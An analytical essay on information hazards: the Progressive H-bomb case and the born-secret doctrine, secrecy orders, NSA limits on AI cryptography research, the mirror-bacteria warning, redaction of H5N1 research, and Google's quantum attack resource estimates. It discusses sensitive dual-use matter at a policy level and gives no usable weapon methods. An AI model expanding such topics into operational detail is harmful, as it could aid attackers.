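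The magazine also cited newspaper and magazine articles, but Warren found them too speculative to matter. They mentioned many ideas without establishing which were right, whereas Morland described the right ones in detail. This distinction is reasonable, because a reader with many guesses still has to work out which are correct. But it does not address the library reports, since Warren's ruling could not retrieve any copies that foreign scientists had already made.

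The lawsuit also gave information away. DeVolpi and three other physicists had reviewed Morland's draft without access to secret information on hydrogen bombs. They had found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas, but could not tell how closely his design resembled a real weapon. The government then stated in public affidavits that his description was essentially correct, if incomplete. The physicists thought the article had almost no value to another country without such confirmation. When they complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn, the Energy Department classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley published it.

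Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, exploited the same problem by running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the winner would be the first design the department classified. The department thus risked identifying the best design by trying to keep it secret. Hansen then described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified the letter, but the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed it on 16 September 1979.

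The government then dropped its case, and the appeals court cancelled the injunction without ruling on the doctrine. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The injunction had delayed it for about six months. A year later, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that Hansen's letter had allowed the government to withdraw while keeping its born-secret interpretation intact.

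The harm Warren feared has not visibly occurred. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, but there is no public evidence that the article helped either. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that the article was harmless, since governments rarely reveal what their weapons scientists have read. Even George Stanford, one of the four Argonne physicists, worried before the lawsuit that the article might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and prompt research that would not otherwise have begun.

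### When public facts add up to a secret

The government's argument about synthesis resembles a rule for its own documents. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the separate items do not already reveal.

Suppose a defence laboratory publishes its job advertisements, equipment purchases and staff travel dates. Each list is harmless alone, but someone who compares them might learn which weapon the laboratory is working on and when it will test it. Officials could classify a document that made the connection and leave the three lists public.

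The rule applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It could cover a hazard catalogue that the Defense Department compiles from textbooks, but not the same catalogue compiled independently by a university. Restricted Data has no such limit. Under the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, an entry on a new kind of nuclear weapon in a private catalogue would be secret as soon as its compilers wrote it.

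Goodale objected that "all 'invention'" combines facts in the public domain, so a government that can classify combinations can classify any new idea in the field. This describes the doctrine fairly. According to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, Morland later compared the doctrine to a permanent gag order, and the Energy Department itself has called it "very controversial". Its defenders can reply that Congress confined this power to one field where a mistake could be exceptionally destructive.

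### Secrecy orders and the quarrel over codes

Outside the nuclear field, the US government's main power over private ideas comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency believes publishing a patent application would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in 1951 to 6,149 in 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

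The Act applies only if an inventor seeks a patent. An inventor who publishes instead gives up ownership of the idea but avoids a secrecy order.

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data | Secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | An official's decision | The definition in the Atomic Energy Act | A defence agency's opinion of a patent application |
| Does it reach private ideas drawn from public sources? | Generally not | Yes, as the government reads the Act | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent |
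| What ends the secrecy | An official's decision | A decision by the Energy Department, sometimes jointly with the Defense Department | The agency's request to lift the order |

Secrecy orders could outlast their purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on an application for radar-absorbing tiles used in a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because it faced a bill of about $650,000 to destroy classified scrap. The secrecy order remained in effect until February 1975.

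These powers were tested in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing work on cryptography, a field the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his colleagues. Davida and Nicolai protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months.

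The NSA then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but could not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Voluntary review avoided a constitutional fight and the need for a law defining the forbidden subject, but it worked only if researchers chose to cooperate.

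In the 1990s, the government tried using export controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised, and in 1996 a federal district court accepted that this restrained his speech. As Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, the case never reached the Supreme Court, so it set no binding national precedent.

The NSA is now considering stricter controls than these. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and ask to see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters's sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should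 decide "who sees what when" in this field. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased AI models to "a secret regulatory regime", but approved of its caution over encryption. He reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One source said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Another said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and bar them from reading it. Similarly, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the defendants in the Progressive case were not allowed to read Warren's classified response to their request to lift the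 injunction.

### Could the doctrine cover technologies that do not exist yet?

A born-secret law has to name its subject in advance, so the statute is itself a short public catalogue of hazards. In 1946 this revealed nothing new, because the attack on Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb works. But if Congress had passed such a law in early 1939, Germany would have learned from it that the American government took the bomb seriously.

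Legislators could avoid revealing a specific fear by restricting a broad category of research, but they would then suppress much harmless work. Suppose a law makes all data on engineering microbes secret, and scientists write 100,000 papers a year on the subject, 10 of them dangerous. If reviewers stop nine of the dangerous papers and mistakenly stop 1 per cent of the rest, they will suppress about 1,000 harmless papers, many of them perhaps useful to medicine. A law that named only mirror bacteria would suppress far fewer, but everyone who read it would learn what Congress feared.

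The same difficulty affects recent proposals for AI. Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They expect the courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the Atomic Energy Acts and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for restricting research. It acknowledges that governments would have to keep updating the list of restricted subjects. If they published the updates, a developer outside the treaty could learn from each one which line of research had become promising. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) more tentatively lists born secret among the precedents that researchers should study.

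The Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which explains how to build a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if its answer is derived entirely from public sources. If anyone can download the model and users can extract such information from it, its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) might themselves be born secret. A developer would struggle to check this alone, because the details of what counts as Restricted Data are secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds, but question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

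A bill now before Congress would have people who already know the secrets do the checking. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, in July 2026. The national laboratories would test advanced models from the largest developers for nuclear risks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The bill counts "the generation of restricted data" as an AI nuclear incident, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). It uses the existing category of restricted data rather than creating a new one for AI.

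Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have succeeded indirectly. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only nine states have one, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired one. But governments also controlled uranium and plutonium throughout this period, so no one can tell from this record how much secrecy contributed. The Nth Country Experiment does not settle the question either, because Alex Wellerstein doubts its design. Most AI research and much of biology involve no material as scarce as plutonium, so controlling them would depend more on secrecy, for which the precedents are poor. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, found that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

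American secrecy law also has little force abroad, and it did not stop Soviet scientists from finding their own design for a hydrogen bomb. A treaty could extend the controls, but only to countries that joined and enforced it. Even so, Warren thought delay alone could matter, noting that Germany began using its V-1 and V-2 weapons too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

DeVolpi and three fellow physicists accepted that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technology, and they wanted better protection for truly sensitive data. But they objected that the system also shielded policy from criticism. In October 1949, a group of leading scientists advised the Atomic Energy Commission against developing the hydrogen bomb, and their report stayed secret until 1974. DeVolpi and his colleagues believed that a public debate might have delayed the weapon without endangering the country.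 That is speculation, but the secrecy kept voters from hearing the advice while it could still have affected the decision.

Secrecy and weapons laws already hamper outside research on AI and biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who test whether AI models help people develop such weapons risk accidentally breaking national security laws or treaties. Instead, they often measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI, is classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check how well these substitute tasks reflect the real danger.

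## Why did scientists publish a warning about mirror bacteria?

Scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria mainly because well-meaning researchers were the people most likely to build them, and nobody could warn all those researchers in secret. No secrecy law governed what could be published on the subject, so the scientists who were worried had to decide for themselves whether to go public. They investigated in private for almost three years before publishing the warning in the journal Science in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report.

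### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Known life almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA of right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot flip every molecule at once, so such a bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

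*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, because immune systems identify invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. These are predictions, since nobody has made a mirror cell.

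### An old idea that few had examined

The danger had been public for 32 years when scientists published their warning. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that after a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, other chemists wrote to Science that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". They wanted anyone who hoped to make such life to consider this before starting. A 2010 Wired article included a similar remark, which James Smith quoted in his *Opening remarks* to a workshop (Smith, 2025). Smith now runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that the warning's authors helped to found. Hardly anyone followed up the letter or the article, because a mirror microbe seemed so far beyond what chemists could make.

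In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia looking for exciting, high-risk ideas that the US National Science Foundation might fund. They chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and funders in China and Europe supported related work.

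This history counts against the argument that an obvious danger needs no announcement. The warning had appeared in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals, yet for a generation it had no visible effect on the people best placed to act on it. Attackers may have overlooked it too, in which case they were less likely to learn of the danger without a new warning than a search of the literature would suggest. The 2024 warning was therefore mainly an attention hazard, because it added a detailed analysis and the signatures of two Nobel laureates to an idea that anyone could have found.

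### The private phase

Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling research files on catastrophic biological risks. These files were at least the beginnings of a private hazard catalogue. A member of the biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the foundation began paying Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity questions, including whether mirror life was dangerous. That same year, another funder was paying scientists to work towards mirror cells. According to Ornes, the biologists at the Virginia workshop did not know about the discussion of whether such cells were dangerous.

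Esvelt grew more worried as he read, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022, he described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and went on to consult ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists. Relman later said that "something about it was new to every person".

Relman then worked with a group that included the chemist Jack Szostak and Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who had shared in the 2019 grant. From late 2023 they presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, thought at first that he could, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. But he found that several earlier steps in the immune response,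 including detecting an invader, depend on molecules of the usual handedness. If those steps fail, the body may never make antibodies.

Adamala and others gave up a goal they had been pursuing, which is fairly strong evidence that they were sincere. Their changes of mind are weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true, because people who remained unconvinced would not have signed the article, and a claim that nobody can test directly is hard to refute by argument.

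In the second half of 2024 the group wrote the article and the report and briefed officials confidentially. Relman spoke to the White House, the defence community and the National Security Agency. Others briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. According to Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass also briefed the security committee of an American synthetic biology consortium a few weeks before publication, on condition that its members kept quiet.

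The private phase let the scientists check their reasoning while they could still decide against publishing. But it also meant that people with grants to work towards a mirror cell spent about four years doing so before they learned of the concern. The delay probably did no damage because they were so far from succeeding, but it might have been disastrous if they had been two years from creating the organism.

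Scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria, but Snyder-Beattie, who works at the same foundation, still keeps some other biological dangers secret.

### The rationale for public release

In a short passage headed "Rationale for Public Release", the technical report concedes that it draws attention to a potentially destructive technology, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. It gives two reasons for going public in this case.

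The first reason was that well-intentioned scientists would probably create mirror bacteria if nobody raised serious concerns. Scientists had long wanted to make them, and funders had paid for early work. An accident could cause irreversible harm, and researchers might make the bacteria more dangerous unintentionally, for example while trying to make them easier to grow.

The second reason was to hinder attackers. The authors thought that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which took about 13 years and nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. A malicious group could not manage that alone and would need help from honest scientists, who might not know they were helping. Publication would make such help much less likely, while giving attackers "very little actionable information" in the near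 term. If honest scientists never developed certain components, the barriers could stay high for much longer.

The scientists published the warning mainly to persuade people not to build mirror bacteria. Glass told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that none of the authors could think of a countermeasure that would save the biosphere. By contrast, publishing Shor's algorithm gave cryptographers time to build a defence.

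### Would well-meaning scientists have built one?

The 2019 grant is the best evidence for the first premise, because its recipients had stated the goal in writing. Zadeh quotes a 2023 scientific review in which the chemist Richard Payne and his colleagues still called mirror life "one of the ultimate applications" of synthetic mirror proteins.

The practical reasons for building a mirror bacterium were already weakening. Researchers had once hoped to use mirror cells to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that chemists can now make such molecules without a cell. Szostak thought the remaining motive was the challenge. Scientists do take on hard projects for that reason, but they may struggle to raise billions of dollars for one that yields no product.

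Scientists with a grant would also still have had much work to do before they produced an organism. There is therefore good evidence that they wanted to make one, but weaker evidence that they would have succeeded.

### Would the warning help an attacker?

The second premise is convincing for the next few years. A terrorist group that could not grow a dangerous strain of anthrax will not build a new form of life. But the claim covers only the near term, and the report will stay public indefinitely. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the Science article, has said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start building on the published research. Starting that work is much easier than completing a mirror bacterium, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the rationale for publishing.

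It is also hard to see why anyone would want a weapon that would kill its owners too. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests that someone might still try because they reject the scientific warnings, believe they could control the risks, or assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. Someone who wants to kill everyone would have a reason to try even if they understood that it could not be controlled.

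The two premises depend on each other. In a comment in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND physical scientist argued that people seeking catastrophic harm will not be able to make mirror organisms unless legitimate organisations develop the methods first. If that is right, a warning can make attackers more interested without helping them much, provided it stops honest laboratories from developing those methods. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a 30-year period.

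| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that laboratories develop the key methods | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| If they do, chance that well-meaning scientists build the organism | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| If they do, chance that an attacker builds it | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Overall chance from well-meaning scientists | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Overall chance from attackers | 0.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

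Here the warning makes attackers five times as likely to use the methods if they exist, but it also makes the methods less likely to exist, so the overall chance that attackers use them barely rises. The risk from well-meaning scientists falls by 19 percentage points.

The answer changes if scientists were very unlikely to take the last step. Suppose the chance that they would is 1 per cent instead of 50, and laboratories are 40 per cent likely to develop the methods with or without a warning. Without a warning, the two risks add up to about 0.8 per cent. With one, the risk from attackers alone is 2 per cent, so publishing does more harm than good. The decision to publish was therefore a bet on the first premise and on honest laboratories heeding the warning.

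### Does AI bring the danger closer?

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Most later accounts give a range of 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, RAND, November 2026) still does. Subtracting the two years since the warning would make the range about 8 to 28 years. Perhaps forecasters consider the range too rough to adjust for two years, or perhaps nobody has recalculated it.

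No one seems to have published a measurement of how much AI shortens the time needed to make mirror bacteria. AI can speed up design, analysis and reading across fields, which matters here because chemists and biologists had missed each other's progress. But researchers still have to make very large molecules and get them to work together. If half of the remaining work is design and analysis that AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is laboratory work that it does not speed up, the total time falls by 45 per cent. An estimate of 10 to 30 years would then become about 5.5 to 16.5 years.

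Even if the shorter range is right, a small group could not overcome the barrier today. But governments would have much less time to agree on rules, and the "near term" would be shorter than the authors expected. A single laboratory advance could also shorten the timeline. Glass told Zadeh that the timelines would change if anyone made a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of the cell that makes proteins.

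### What has happened since

Researchers have scaled back or abandoned the funded projects, according to Ireland, and the scientists who published the warning do not believe that anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues, however, note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The published warning was only partly responsible for the abandoned projects, because Adamala and others changed their minds in private conversations before it appeared.

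The warning's effect on other people is easier to see. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an appeal for measures to prevent mirror life. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not fund research aimed at creating it. In Britain, the national funding agency UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. When a member of the House of Lords asked about restricting public money, the science minister Lord Vallance spoke in general terms about working with researchers and funders to assess risks (UK Parliament's *Molecular Biology* (2025)).

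UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though it cannot impose one. Ornes reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief in March 2026. According to United Nations University, the brief calls for clear red lines, stronger monitoring and perhaps a dedicated global forum well before mirror life becomes feasible.

Much of the discussion has taken place at meetings, including the *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025), held at the Institut Pasteur in June, and a two-day US National Academies workshop in Washington that September. Participants called for a research agenda and clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and reassess. But one planning committee member thought it was too early to decide how to reduce the risk, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports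 that significant evidence is lacking and that views on the threat vary.

Kalra and colleagues at RAND rejected secrecy as "infeasible and destabilizing", because many countries have the necessary materials and skills and would suspect a secretive rival of building a weapon. They want the United States to commit publicly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to work with China on collective restraint. The technical report's rationale for openness did not stress that secrecy could make rivals suspicious, but the KGB's unsupported claims to Soviet scientists about American germ weapons make this argument more persuasive.

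In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found that governments had not yet set out any policy response and that few people outside specialist circles had heard of mirror life. They recommended that governments lead an effort to explain it, with careful use of analogies and different messages for different audiences.

Even some specialists had missed the warning. In October 2025 Zadeh attended iGEM, a large synthetic biology competition in Paris, which had scheduled one talk on mirror life. In a poll, most of the audience said they had heard of the term only briefly or not at all, although about a third had read about it extensively. The talk took place ten months after the article appeared, and the young biologists who chose to attend were the kind of people the authors most needed to reach.

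The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked for the National Academies workshop and supplies staff for a Carnegie Endowment working group that is drafting policy recommendations. Coefficient Giving helps pay for the fund. Because the same fund is involved in both efforts, the number of meetings is a poor measure of how many people reached the same conclusion independently. The fund's involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, though, and the Washington workshop gave critics a platform.

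The next major conference was scheduled for September 2026 at the National University of Singapore, with red lines on the agenda. Its conclusions do not appear to be public yet. Work on defences has also begun. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life.

### The critics

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that a mirror bacterium would survive for long. He argues that it would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not eat most of what they eat. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the report, replies that some common nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could live on them. It would grow slowly, but if little or nothing killed it, its numbers would still grow exponentially.

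Oehm's reply shows that survival is possible, but not that it is likely. How well the organism would compete in real soil or seawater is an open question, as participants at the Washington workshop noted. Ellington also thinks the alarm came far too early. He worries about what else a campaign might prevent 25 years in advance, and he puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He still wants the discussion to continue, and at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

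Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade trying to make that ribosome. He considers mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and wants rules to distinguish them from mirror molecules, which could become useful medicines. The scientists who published the warning agree with much of this, and they recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, draws the same distinction.

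Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, while Adamala thinks getting from one to the other would be fairly straightforward. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, could accept mirror ribosomes used outside cells if nobody ever took the next step. But a promise not to take that step would bind only the people who made it, and anyone could read the published method.

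Alexander Titus, a member of the American commission on emerging biotechnology, objects that a hypothetical doomsday "distracts from solving real, measurable" biological threats. He also fears that biosecurity experts will become like the boy who cried wolf. Vaughn Cooper, who co-wrote the report, answers that prevention is far better than countermeasures, and asks whether anyone really wants to risk being wrong.

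Cooper's reasoning, like Judge Warren's in the Progressive case, could justify almost any precaution, but it is more persuasive here because the precaution sacrifices less. A funder who refuses to support mirror bacteria gives up an organism with few foreseeable benefits. Refusing to support mirror ribosomes might delay new medicines, so it needs better evidence. Titus's complaint applies most strongly to the time and attention that experts spend on the subject, which they could have given to existing diseases.

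### Gathering evidence without building the organism

The most direct way to learn whether animals can fight off a mirror bacterium would be to infect some with one. But that would require creating the bacterium, and if animals could not fight it off, researchers could not undo the experiment. Scientists therefore need indirect evidence, some of which they can gather at little risk.

Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Researchers can also expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which chemists already make. The immune system recognizes some sugars in both left- and right-handed forms, which gives sceptics reason for hope. Fady's organisation has listed research questions and attached grants to them, for experiments that would not bring a mirror cell any closer. Adamala and colleagues also recommended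 research on immunity and detection that does not require mirror bacteria.

But such experiments can settle only part of the argument. A whole bacterium presents an immune system with thousands of different molecules at once, and it multiplies. If immune cells responded well to one mirror protein, Esvelt could reasonably say that the bacterium might still overwhelm them, and if they didn't respond, Ellington could say that it would starve anyway. Researchers could learn more by testing larger and more complete sets of mirror parts, but this would tend to advance the technology, because someone would need those same parts to build the organism.

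Some findings about mirror bacteria would be dangerous in themselves. Esvelt told Ornes that the main remaining uncertainty is which type would have the worst consequences. A precise answer would be a data hazard of the most serious kind, and nobody needs it to decide against building any of them. Adamala and colleagues want countermeasure research to be open and international so that countries trust one another, but that openness will be hard to maintain if a study meant to improve defences reveals which defences fail.

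The critics have a fair complaint about the burden of proof. The scientists who published the warning do not want mirror life built unless "compelling evidence" shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. If only building it could provide that evidence, the ban is permanent in practice. Esvelt is comfortable with that and would pause the work "perhaps indefinitely", in Ornes's words. Others may accept a permanent ban on the organism but resist a ban on every component that leads to it.

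### How to tell whether the warning helped

The absence of mirror bacteria in 2040 would prove little, because it would fit both a successful warning and Zhu's view that they were always far out of reach. Funding records would be more informative. The warning will have made a difference if funders in several countries received proposals for mirror cells after 2024 and rejected them because of it, or if a laboratory close to making a dangerous component stopped for that reason. Surveys could show whether biologists who had never heard of mirror life in 2025 know about it a few years later.

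The clearest evidence of harm would be a memo like Zawahiri's in which someone gave the Science article as their reason for starting a programme. It would also count against publication if a state began secret work because it suspected a rival of doing the same, or if nervous funders abandoned research on mirror molecules that the authors had meant to protect, and useful medicines were lost as a result.

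Any harm from the warning would probably take longer to notice than any benefit. Funders announce their refusals, but a secret programme leaves few public traces, and Kalra and colleagues warn that there are few reliable early signs that anyone is close to making mirror life. Work can also continue unnoticed during a pause. After the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year halt on funding for certain risky virus experiments in 2017, Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, noticed that a batch of papers appeared almost at once. It seemed to her that the work had continued during the halt.

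## Can a warning be given while the details are withheld?

People can often give a warning without the details, but attackers learn from the warning that there is something to find. Selective disclosure means releasing the warning, or part of a finding, while withholding what would most help an attacker. It works best when defenders can act without the details and attackers are unlikely to work them out soon.

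The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had few details to withhold, because nobody had made any. Researchers who have already altered a virus or found a weakness in encryption have more to withhold. They can publish the finding without the methods or data, delay publication, tell defenders first, or prove that they have found something without revealing what it is. Most cases combine several of these measures.

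### Coordinated disclosure in software

Computer security researchers argued for years about whether to publish the details of newly found software flaws. Some wanted to publish nothing, because the details would serve as instructions for criminals. Others wanted to publish everything, so that users could protect themselves and software makers would feel pressure to act. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field largely settled on coordinated disclosure, which is now an international standard. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The wait is typically a few months, but often longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards.

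The security company Trail of Bits says the recommended practice is to wait 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the full details of a vulnerability (Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*). If half of the remaining users install the patch each week, about 5 per cent are still exposed after 30 days. People who find vulnerabilities still eventually publish the technical details, because other defenders rely on them.

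Withholding the details of a software flaw until it is patched depends on a fix being possible. A dangerous virus has no maker who can repair it, and a vaccine may take years, so an embargo would have no obvious end. The people who need to prepare include hospitals, health departments and drug companies around the world, too many to tell in confidence. Instructions for making a pathogen also stay useful to attackers for as long as enough people are unprotected, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to them soon after it is patched.

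### Mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin

The Australian mousepox team published its result in 2001, including the method. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts thought publication helped the security field, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus and prompted work on drugs to treat the disease. Drug developers could have acted on that warning without the method. But the finding was simple enough to describe in a sentence, so any explanation of why the vaccine had failed would probably have revealed most of it.

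American officials tried redaction with research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus did not spread reliably between people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections from 2003 to early 2018. Ron Fouchier's team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo had shown, through different experiments, that the virus could become contagious among mammals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government would give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

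Laboratories in many countries watch for dangerous changes in bird flu, and they wanted to know which mutations to look for, but nobody had a system for sharing the details only with those who needed them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up a workable one quickly, and favoured full publication. On 30 March, after reading revised papers, the advisory board reversed its recommendation to withhold the details. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

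The attempt at redaction held back the details for four to six months. During the dispute, officials drew up new rules for vetting experiments before funding them. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the adversaries, because withholding the mutations hampers the people who monitor the natural virus, even though publishing them helps someone who wants to misuse them.

In the botulinum toxin case, withholding the genetic sequence made it harder to find out whether the danger was real. The journal had accepted the omission because, as far as anyone knew, no antitoxin worked against the new toxin. But the omission also limited the number of laboratories that could develop a treatment. Other laboratories did not publish their correction of the claim about antitoxins until 2016. In a commentary on the correction, the microbiologist Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede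 competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. When scientists withhold data, outsiders cannot easily tell such motives from caution.

Lewis and colleagues thought the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure about the toxin, since it was more plausible as a weapon of terror than as a cause of global catastrophe. Redaction works worst when defenders need much the same details as an attacker would, as they did with both the toxin and bird flu.

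### Google's proof without details

Cryptographers can sometimes withhold a method and still prove that they have it. At the end of March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much of the internet, using fewer computing resources than earlier methods.

An elliptic-curve private key is a very large number. The public key is the point you get by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times, using a special rule for adding points on a curve. An ordinary computer cannot work backwards from the point to the number in any useful time. Shor's algorithm could do so on a quantum computer, and most of its work would consist of adding points. The Google team had designed two circuits, or sequences of operations, that add points using fewer computing resources.

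| Google's estimates for breaking one key | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 1,450 |
| Toffoli gates | at most 90 million | at most 70 million |
| Full running time | about 23 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| Time needed once the public key is known | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |

A logical qubit is a reliable qubit built from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time. The time in the last row is shorter because the machine can do half of the calculation before it receives the key it will attack. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief with such a machine might intercept a payment and forge a replacement. The team estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits would be enough,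 nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

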